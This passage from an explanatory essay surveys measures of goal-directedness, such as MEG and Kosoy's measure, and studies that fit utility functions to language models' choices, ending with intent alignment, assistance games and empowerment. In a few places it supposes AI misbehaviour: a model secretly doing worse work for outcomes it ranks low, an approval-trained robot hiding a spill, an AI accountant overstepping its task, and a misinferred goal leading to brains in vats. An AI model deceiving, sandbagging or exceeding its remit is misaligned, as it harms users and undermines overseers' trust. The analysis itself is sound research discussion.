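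The best-fitting version assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

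MEG doesn't change when we rescale the utility function. It is 0 for any utility function whose value the system can't affect, so the mouse can't be goal-directed towards the weather. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. Even then, we can't rule out a perverse planner if we don't know the utility function.

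When the utility function is unknown, we look for the one that predicts best, which could bring back the contrived functions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions of chosen variables that exclude the system's own actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so measuring its goal-directedness with respect to that text would not be informative.

MEG still depends heavily on which variables the utility function can use. Suppose a mouse always goes left. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, its MEG is 0, because it gets the cheese half the time. If utility can also depend on where the cheese was, we can reward the mouse for getting cheese on the left and for missing cheese on the right, and its MEG rises to 0.69. The cheese's location and whether the mouse got it together determine which way the mouse went, so this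 utility function in effect rewards the mouse for going left.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in Cliff World, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. They made an optimal policy choose at random more and more often. As expected, its MEG fell towards 0, whether they measured it against the true reward function or used a neural network to search for the best one.

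In the next experiment, the goal grew from one square to as many as four, which made the task easier. The best policy's MEG for the true reward function fell, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying to do it. But MEG stayed high when it was measured for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. The utility function that predicts best may therefore be narrower than the goal an agent was given.

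The measure may also give a high score to a means instead of an end. Suppose the mouse's moves affect how hungry it will be next week only through whether it gets cheese today. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse will then seem at least as goal-directed towards getting cheese today as towards avoiding hunger next week. This is useful for detecting long-term goals early, but not for identifying which goal is final.

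MEG also depends on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

A thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature would get a high MEG, even though it follows a very simple rule. Vanessa Kosoy proposes a measure that also accounts for how hard it is to match the agent's performance.

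She first rejects the idea that a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some utility function and some beliefs. Any policy could meet this condition if we chose a contrived utility function or contrived beliefs, for example that any other action would lead to disaster.

Her definition compares the policy π with every policy that does at least as well. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function U and beliefs ζ, every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

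C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

C measures complexity. It includes the length of a program and the time and memory that the program needs, because "do whatever is best by U" is a short description of a policy that may take enormous effort to carry out. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point that favours simple worlds. (Kosoy later found that a version using only program length also works, because no program can compute the ideal starting beliefs.)

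For example, suppose a Go player's policy, including all her habits, has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits. The simplest policy that wins as often as she does has a complexity of 600,000 bits. The utility function "win at Go" has a complexity of 1,000 bits, and we can ignore the complexity of her beliefs. Her goal-directed intelligence is then at least 600,000 − 1,000 = 599,000 bits.

Now take the contrived utility function that rewards her for playing exactly as she does. Stating it means describing her whole policy, so it also takes about 1,000,000 bits. Her own policy is one of those that do at least as well, so g can be at most 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0, give or take a few bits. Finding a shorter way to write the function wouldn't raise g, because we could use the same shortcut to write her policy. The rock's g is also at most about 0, because its policy is so simple that no utility function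 could be much simpler.

Kosoy conjectures that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. In the formal version, a policy is highly intelligent with respect to two different pairs of utility function and beliefs. If its intelligence is high enough for a given small ε, the best policy for the second pair loses at most ε as measured by the first pair.

Kosoy sets this against Armstrong's thesis that we can't deduce preferences from behaviour alone. One critic objected that two utility functions could still have the same best policy, so we wouldn't know which one was right. Kosoy replied that we don't always need to know, because an assistant needs to act well according to the unknown utility function, and two functions with the same best policy recommend the same actions. But as the hatchery example showed, they may recommend different actions when the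 environment changes.

Kosoy also said that the formal version of her conjecture is probably false, although some other version might be true. Even a true version wouldn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because it would apply only to agents that are good at getting what they want. That restriction is a normative assumption, and it rules out the perverse planner.

### From a measure to a probability

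Kosoy uses a related idea in PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. In this proposal, an AI looks for the agents that caused it to exist, works out which of them is its user, and helps that user. To do so it has to infer the user's utility function, using the formula

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user's, by U)

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. The numerator gives more weight to simple utility functions, and the denominator gives more weight to those the user is unusually good at maximising.

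A commenter worried that the formula would favour "acts exactly like this brain". Suppose the Go player has made 10 million choices, each between two moves. A random policy that tosses a coin for each choice would match all of hers with probability 2^(−10,000,000). That improbability more than offsets the 1,000,000 bits it takes to describe her policy. Suppose a random policy would win as often as she does with probability 2^(−4,000,000), which is far higher because there are many ways to win.

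The reply is that random policies should be random programs, with shorter ones more likely, rather than policies that toss coins. The probability of drawing her own program is then about 2^(−1,000,000), however many moves she makes, and the probability of drawing one that wins as often as she does is about 2^(−600,000).

| Utility function | Length in bits | Score with coin tosses | Score with random programs |
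|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Go | 1,000 | 2^3,999,000 | 2^599,000 |
| Play exactly as she does | 1,000,000 | 2^9,000,000 | 1 |
| Lose at Go | 1,001 | 2^(−1,001) | 2^(−1,001) |
| Nothing matters | 10 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−10) |

With random programs, "win at Go" is by far the most probable goal. The exponent, 599,000, equals her goal-directed intelligence. The formula also gives a low probability to the hypothesis that she wants to lose, because almost any policy would be at least as good at losing as hers.

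A harder objection to answer involves two utility functions for happiness. One measures happiness by certain chemicals in the brain, and the other represents the kind of happiness that people would want after careful thought. The first is probably simpler, and people's everyday behaviour may score about equally well on both. If the second takes 20 more bits to specify, the formula makes it about a million times less probable. An AI that relied on the formula might then try to keep people's brains in vats. The AI would also have to estimate K(U), since no program can compute it in general.

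### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are less damaging to MEG than they suggest. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one that wanders at random. The same is true if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 in the first case, and also in the second if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every behaviour would then get the same score. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence the chosen variables provide for a goal, and in these cases they provide none.

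Their objection about detail is stronger. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow? We could answer some of these questions by watching the mouse in new situations, but we could always describe its goal in more detail and ask again. This problem arises even in Cliff World, a tiny grid where a narrower goal predicted the agent better than the true one.

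Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. The first mouse's best move depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do, and the same holds in reverse. MEG treats the rest of the world as an environment that doesn't reason about the agent, and methods that drop this assumption quickly become too slow. This limits what we can measure, but as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

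Perhaps we could find goals by looking inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that very different weights can implement the same goal. The failure of two kinds of classifier seems too little evidence for this conclusion. The weights determine what a network does, so we could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more hopeful about this approach. It probes language models for representations relevant to their goals, partly because the assumptions needed to identify a goal from behaviour are unlikely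 to hold for these models.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that to decide whether something is an agent, we have to choose where it ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and we need some further principle to dismiss this goal as meaningless. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain, but leave the details to future work.

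Orseau and colleagues would not disagree, since they describe their probability as subjective. The measures all depend on choices such as a list of goals, a set of variables or a programming language, but that doesn't make the results arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet once we choose the frame, we can't choose how fast a train is moving. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can convert speeds from one frame to another, while nobody has a general rule for converting goals.

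For programming languages, there is a partial rule. If we change the language, Kosoy's measure changes by at most a constant, which depends on how hard it is to translate between the two languages. Suppose that constant is 10,000 bits. The Go player's score of 599,000 then stays above 588,000 in both languages, so both count her as highly goal-directed. A thermostat's score might be positive in one and zero in the other. (A language designed to give a strange answer could make the constant enormous.)

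The choice between the two kinds of happiness depended on only 20 bits, so a change of language could easily reverse it. So we can be much more confident that a complex agent has some utility function than that it has a particular one rather than a similar one. An assistant needs to know which function it is, because the two may differ on whether people should live in vats.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to watch AIs interact with each other in realistic simulations, without first assigning them goals. This could reveal dangerous behaviour directly, but we would still need some account of an AI's goals to predict what it will do in situations nobody has simulated.

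## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Language models are a convenient test case for attributing utility functions. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, change a single word at a time, and start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Several groups have fitted utility functions to models' choices this way, and some have also checked whether these functions predict anything else the models do.

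### From pairs of outcomes to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two options, because models often favour one letter. The share of answers that favour outcome x over outcome y estimates the probability that the model chooses x.

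They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ, with variance σ². If these variations are independent and follow a normal distribution,

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

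For example, suppose every variance is 1/2, so that the square root is 1. If a model picks a parrot over a kayak 69 per cent of the time, the parrot's mean utility must be 0.5 higher, because Φ(0.5) is 0.69. If it picks the kayak over $10 84 per cent of the time, the kayak's mean utility must be 1 higher than that of $10. The fitted function then predicts that the model will pick the parrot over $10 with probability Φ(1.5), or 93 per cent. We can test the function by measuring its held-out accuracy, which is how often it predicts the preferred option in pairs that we didn't use to fit it.

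With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask a model about them all. Mazeika and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

The distances between these utilities come from how consistently a model chooses, whereas the traveller's came from choices between lotteries. The two methods can give different distances, so Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether each lottery's utility equalled the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

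Other signs of coherence increased with capability. Larger models were more decisive, and the utility functions predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

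Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing because the value of a life depended on the country. Utility rose roughly with the logarithm of quantities such as the number of lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to small errors. If utility is ln N plus a constant for each country, a difference of 2.3 between two constants gives a ratio of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in that difference doubles or halves the ratio.

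### Comparing the utilities of different models

Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by calculating the cosine similarity between their lists of mean utilities. This is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. If each list has a mean of zero, the cosine similarity equals the correlation, so we can convert it into the individual-alignment measure IA. More capable models had more similar utilities, probably because developers train them on overlapping data.

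Mazeika and colleagues also asked a language model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, which corresponds to an IA of 0.90. For the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump, the correlation was 0.13, which corresponds to an IA of 0.34. The politicians did not answer the questions themselves, so these numbers measure how similar the model's impressions of them are.

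In another experiment, they trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members were language models with profiles drawn from US census data. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. So developers can train a model to give answers that at least approximately fit a chosen utility function.

### Working for a preferred outcome

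Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when a good result would bring about something they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the mean held-out accuracy was 0.944 and the lowest was 0.889.

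Part of this accuracy comes from easy comparisons. In the religious domain, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three lowest-ranked saved one, so we could predict many choices just by comparing the numbers of people saved. Policies have no such natural order, but the mean accuracy for them was still 0.921.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome, and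 they agreed on a winner in 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs.

They ran three further comparisons to check that the quality of the texts could change and that the judges would notice.

| Prompt for the first text | Prompt for the second text | Wins for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make a great effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
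| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first row is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the prize may have had a small effect or none. Urging the model to make an effort clearly improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred prize did so in none. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Even when the prize was saving 1,000 people, the models did no better work than with no prize.

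### What the gap means for attribution

A fitted utility function could describe real preferences that don't affect effort. A translator may much prefer one charity to another and still work equally carefully for both. In terms of planners and reward functions, her planner uses the reward function to choose between charities but not to decide how hard to work. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. They didn't ignore the prizes entirely, since harmful prizes made their work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid such causes. Finally, a model may have no preferences about the outcomes and answer as it predicts a thoughtful person would.

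The fitted functions are good summaries of how models answer one kind of question, which is enough if a utility function is only meant to summarise choices. If it is meant to describe something in the model that explains its behaviour more widely, it should also predict behaviour that we didn't use to fit it, but the fitted functions didn't predict the models' effort on these tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This seems right about the risk that a model will secretly work less hard for people it ranks low. It is less reassuring about an AI that decides which of two hospitals gets a shipment of medicine, because that decision closely resembles the questions used to fit the utilities. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which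 requests they refused, although the results for task performance were mixed.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

If a model says it would rather receive a kayak than a parrot, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, call this a stated preference, because the model receives neither. To measure revealed preferences, they offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and required each model to start the one it chose.

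In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the tasks were matched for output length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for writing less would not easily explain the difference, since it would apply equally to creative tasks.

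In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. According to the fitted scores, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also let each model write 20 essays about anything it liked, then constructed questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real ones from Quora. This is better evidence of a lasting disposition than consistent answers are, because the models showed the same preference in two different kinds of behaviour.

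Wang and colleagues also used agentic tasks, which a model carries out in several steps, often with tools. The tasks came from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Models tended to prefer scientific and technical work, and to avoid work in property, retail and finance. Their rankings of these sectors were less alike than their rankings of questions, with typical rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.79 for questions. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped each answer after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but the models weren't told about this limit before they chose.

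Economists pay people according to their choices so that people lose something by answering untruthfully. Wang and colleagues say that having to do the chosen task plays the same role for a model. But payment works because we already know that people want money, whereas the experiment is meant to test whether a model cares which task it does. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask the same models for stated preferences about the same tasks, so their results don't show how often the two kinds of preference differ.

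AI companies have started to run similar tests. With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report the models' revealed preferences between tasks, but cover only five features: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves.

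### Which axioms hold

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments by answering with a single letter. Each investment was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks one by the formula for a noisily rational agent, with logits in place of values and a setting called the temperature in place of λ. For the seven models whose internal workings are public, Buchanan and Foster could therefore measure the strength of a preference directly from the logits. For the others, they mostly estimated it from repeated answers.

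They scored each model from 0 to 1 on six conditions.

| Condition | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers higher return with lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Answers with one of the letters offered | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Ignores an added option that is worse than both others | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Treats two identical options equally | 0.000 | 0.836 |

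The condition in the fifth row is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. Suppose a model picks investment A twice as often as B. Adding a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either shouldn't change that ratio. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to the ratio changing by a factor of about 15. In the last row, a score near 0 means the model almost always picked the same letter when both letters stood for the same investment.

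The models ranked investments consistently, but irrelevant features changed how strongly the models seemed to prefer one investment to another. The high scores for transitivity and continuity also depend on averaging over both orders of the options. Buchanan and Foster note that favouring a letter is harmless when the options are identical, and that these instabilities can change a model's choice only when it is nearly indifferent between the options.

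They then fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. Every model's β was positive, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a choice between a return of 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. GPT-4o's β of 0.007 gives utilities of about 6.0 and 4.7, so it should take the safer investment. For GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, they are about 6.8 and 7.8, so it should take the riskier one. A customer who switched between these two OpenAI models might get different investments without having changed her instructions. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to have a chosen β and found that its later choices matched the target closely.

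### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

A fitted utility function may also count a model's mistakes as preferences. To avoid this, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors together from choices in three games about shared resources. The utility function has weights for the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the effect on the environment. Five other numbers describe how the model decides: how reliably it picks better actions, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses completely at random.

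For example, suppose that for each token (here a unit of money) a player contributes, that player loses 0.5 and the other gains 0.8. The partner copies what the model did in the previous round. A selfish player who plans ahead will contribute, since giving up 0.5 now brings in 0.8 next round. A short-sighted player who cares equally about both players' earnings will also contribute. In the last round, however, the selfish player will stop and the other will continue. If a model never contributes, it may be both selfish and short-sighted. To separate such explanations, Abels and colleagues used 500 versions of each game, with one to five rounds and different rules for the partner. They told the model which rule the partner followed, so that they wouldn't have to guess what the model expected the partner to do.

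The method still relies on normative assumptions. It assumes that making an action better never makes a model less likely to choose it, which rules out a perverse planner, and that no model wants to harm the environment for its own sake. It may also count any systematic mistake that isn't among the five as a preference.

Abels and colleagues tested three models, with and without instructions to adopt particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment. Allowing for errors improved predictions of choices not used for fitting, and a utility function fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. The models broadly followed the priorities in their instructions, though how closely varied by priority, model and game. The researchers also gave the models 15 separate tests of preferences about money, fairness and the environment, ten of them established and five designed for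 the study. The preferences inferred from these tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games.

### Wording, order and context

If small changes to a question change the answer, the answers may not express a preference. Mazeika and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing A and B with other labels, and placing the question after a long passage of code. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated. This is good evidence that the utilities don't depend on superficial features of the prompt, but in every version the model was still choosing between two described outcomes.

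The order of the options has a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose may always pick "A" to express indifference. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. The results for identical investments fit this explanation, because a model should be indifferent between them. Mazeika and colleagues add that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better, but this is weaker evidence, because removing any bias unrelated to the outcomes would improve the fit.

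Wang and colleagues are stricter, and count preference cycles as incoherent even if the order of the options causes them. The choice of standard affects the results. In the agentic tasks, more capable models seemed to have more coherent preferences, but when the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles shrank to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. For questions, the correlation was still −0.60.

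Changes of context are harder to dismiss, because telling a model in one sentence to answer as Sanders or as Trump produced very different utility functions. A fitted function therefore describes a model together with its prompt. People mostly use models with instructions, and an AI system's developer may add some that the user never sees, so defining a model's own preferences as those it expresses without such an instruction would leave out most use.

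### What a high similarity score would show

Suppose we ask a person and a language model the same questions, fit utilities to their answers, and get an IA of 0.90. This would show that they rank the listed outcomes similarly, and that we could often use the person's utilities to predict the model's answers to similar questions.

A person and a model with similar utilities overall could still disagree completely about something important. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, in which either one person or 1,000 people survive, from either country X or country Y. Both assign a utility of 1 to saving 1,000 people and −1 to saving one. The person then adds 0.1 for country X and subtracts 0.1 for country Y, while the model does the reverse. The correlation is 0.98 and IA is 0.90, because the number of survivors accounts for nearly all the variation. But whenever the numbers are equal, they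 choose opposite countries. We should therefore also compare their utilities among outcomes that differ only in nationality, where IA would be 0.

A high score could even reflect a conflict. In outcomes such as "You receive $500,000", the word "you" refers to whoever is choosing, like the hidden "I" in a goal. If a person and a model both rank this outcome highly, they may each want the money for themselves.

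We also couldn't tell from the score whether the model would work hard for the outcomes it ranks highly, or choose the same way in a game or with different instructions. A high score would be even weaker evidence if developers had trained the model to match the person's answers, because the model could have learned to answer the questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere. To check whether the utilities predict behaviour in other settings, we would have to fit them in one setting and test them in another, as Abels and colleagues did with their games.

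## Definitions of alignment that do not rely on similar utility functions

A utility function fitted to one kind of choice may not predict an agent's other choices, and some agents may not have a utility function at all. Several researchers have therefore defined alignment in terms of what an AI is trying to do, how it learns, what it enables people to do, or which rules it follows. To apply these definitions, we still need to know something about the AI, and often about the person too.

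### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He calls this intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave the example of a misaligned AI that wants the distant future to contain a lot of paperclips, while people want humanity to flourish.

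Christiano's definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples for a woman because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it is trying to get her what she wants and is only mistaken about what that is. A utility function fitted to its purchases would rank apples above oranges, unlike hers, so the assistant would look misaligned.

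An AI can also share someone's goals without doing what she wants. The same woman wants her parents to be well looked after, but she doesn't want her accountant to turn up at their house. An AI accountant with her utility function might go there anyway if it believed a visit would do more good, by her standards, than finishing her tax return.

Rohin Shah defended the definition because it separates motivation from competence. He argued that an AI that is trying to help will probably see that it should learn more about people's values before doing anything irreversible, so its mistakes are less likely to be catastrophic than the successes of a capable AI with other aims. Wei Dai replied that the definition classes some urgent problems as mere incompetence. A well-meaning AI might persuade people of a false moral argument, or give them power faster than their moral judgement can develop.

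Vanessa Kosoy asked how to distinguish an AI that is mistaken about what someone wants from one that has a different aim. Suppose an AI uses inverse reinforcement learning with a bad model of human behaviour, infers a completely wrong reward function and pursues it. We could say that it is trying to do what the person wants and failing, or that it is trying to do something else. We faced the same choice between planners and reward functions with people who make mistakes.

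We could test the shopping assistant by telling it that the woman prefers oranges. If it understands this and still buys apples, it probably wasn't trying to get her what she wants. If it switches to oranges, it may be trying to help her, or it may want to keep her trust for some other purpose. We need to identify only one motive, not a whole utility function, but the assistant's behaviour may not reveal even that. We can't be sure of the motive from its training objective either. As Christiano points out, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't try to maximise it.

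### Learning what someone wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an AI should be uncertain about a person's utility function and learn about it while helping, which they modelled as an assistance game. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns to act and share a reward function that depends on a parameter θ. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each value. The robot is aligned if it maximises the expected reward given what it has learned. The two players still have the same utility function, but the robot doesn't know exactly what it is.

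*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a simple repeated assistance game in which the assistant sees what the person does and then responds. For example, suppose a woman is equally likely to want tea or coffee. She sets out a cup or a mug, and her robot makes a drink. The reward is 1 if it makes the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. The robot believes she sets out a cup 90 per cent of the time when she wants tea and 10 per cent when she wants coffee. If it sees a cup, it gives tea a probability of 0.9.

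Suppose the robot can also ask her, which reduces its reward by 0.2. Before she sets anything out, the expected reward is 0.5 from guessing and 0.8 from asking, so the robot should ask. Once it sees a cup, the expected reward from guessing is 0.9, so it should make tea. If a designer programmed in a fixed guess about her tastes, the robot would lose this incentive to ask.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) gives another advantage of assistance games over training an AI on human feedback, which is that the AI has no incentive to deceive. If a robot's reward is a person's approval, it may gain by hiding a spill from them. In an assistance game, a spill the person would mind lowers the reward whether or not they find out.

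But the robot can learn from the cup only if it knows how her wants affect what she does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's entire policy. If she always sets out a cup, the cup is no evidence of what she wants. If she uses cups for coffee and the robot assumes otherwise, it will make the wrong drink. *AssistanceZero* suggests that researchers rarely train assistants this way partly because it requires an accurate model of people, and partly because the best action is very hard to compute under this kind of uncertainty. So we still need assumptions about how rational people are, and we can't get those from behaviour alone.

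*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being uncertain about which utility function someone has is different from being uncertain about whether they have one. Our robot considers only tea and coffee, so the probabilities it assigns to them always add up to 1. If the woman wants water, or has no settled preference, the robot can never learn this, and it may become nearly certain that she wants tea and stop asking.

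Assistance games therefore leave the AI with the problem of inferring a person's utility function. If we train the AI instead of programming its objective, we also have to find out whether it is trying to maximise the person's reward.

### Giving people more control

An AI might be able to help people without knowing what they want. A parent can't be sure what a child will care about as an adult, but can help the child become able to do many things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real use of AI assistants, gives a reason to consider this approach, warning that AIs optimised for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment.

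In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues train an AI to maximise a person's effective empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect what happens later. For a person in a given state, it is the average value of

log₂ (P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state))

and the AI maximises the discounted sum of these averages over time. If we define alignment this way, an AI is more aligned with a person the more it increases this sum.

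Suppose someone stands between two doors that lead to different rooms, and is equally likely to try either. If both doors are unlocked, knowing which one the person tries raises the probability of the corresponding room from 1/2 to 1. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over the two doors, is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If both doors are locked, the person stays in the same place whichever they try, so the average is 0. An assistant can therefore raise the average from 0 to 1 bit by unlocking both doors, without knowing which room the person wants to enter.

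Myers and colleagues estimate empowerment in larger environments by training neural networks to recognise which later states tend to follow from a situation, once with the person's latest action included and once without it. The difference between the networks' scores in the two cases estimates how much the action mattered, and the AI receives this difference as its reward.

They also prove that, for a noisily rational person and a discount factor close enough to 1,

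√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, e is about 2.72, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. Raising E therefore raises the lowest value that J could have. However, the theorem averages over reward functions spread uniformly across the possible states, so it doesn't guarantee that empowerment helps someone with a particular goal.

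Myers and colleagues first tested their method on a grid where a simulated person walks to a goal while the AI moves obstacles. With two obstacles, an earlier empowerment method called AvE did about as well as the new method and learned faster. With five or more, the new method did much better, while AvE did worse than an AI that acted at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a simulated person trained to imitate recorded play. The table shows the average rewards.

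| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the AI learned to wait for the simulated person to put an onion in a pot and then add one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. An AI that inferred the person's reward never did much better than one that acted at random, and in Cramped Room it did much worse. These results are encouraging, but Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people.

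They acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. A couple will have fewer choices of holiday if they have a child, but we wouldn't want an AI to stop them from becoming parents. The measure also counts how many futures a person can choose between, regardless of how much the differences matter. If every option is equally likely, a choice between 1,000 shades of paint counts as about 10 bits, while a choice between two careers counts as only 1. The designers could leave shades of paint out of the description of a state, but they would then be judging what the person values.

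Someone who always takes the left-hand door has no effective empowerment in that situation, even if every door is open, because we learn nothing from seeing which one they try. An AI could increase their effective empowerment by making them less sure of where they want to go.

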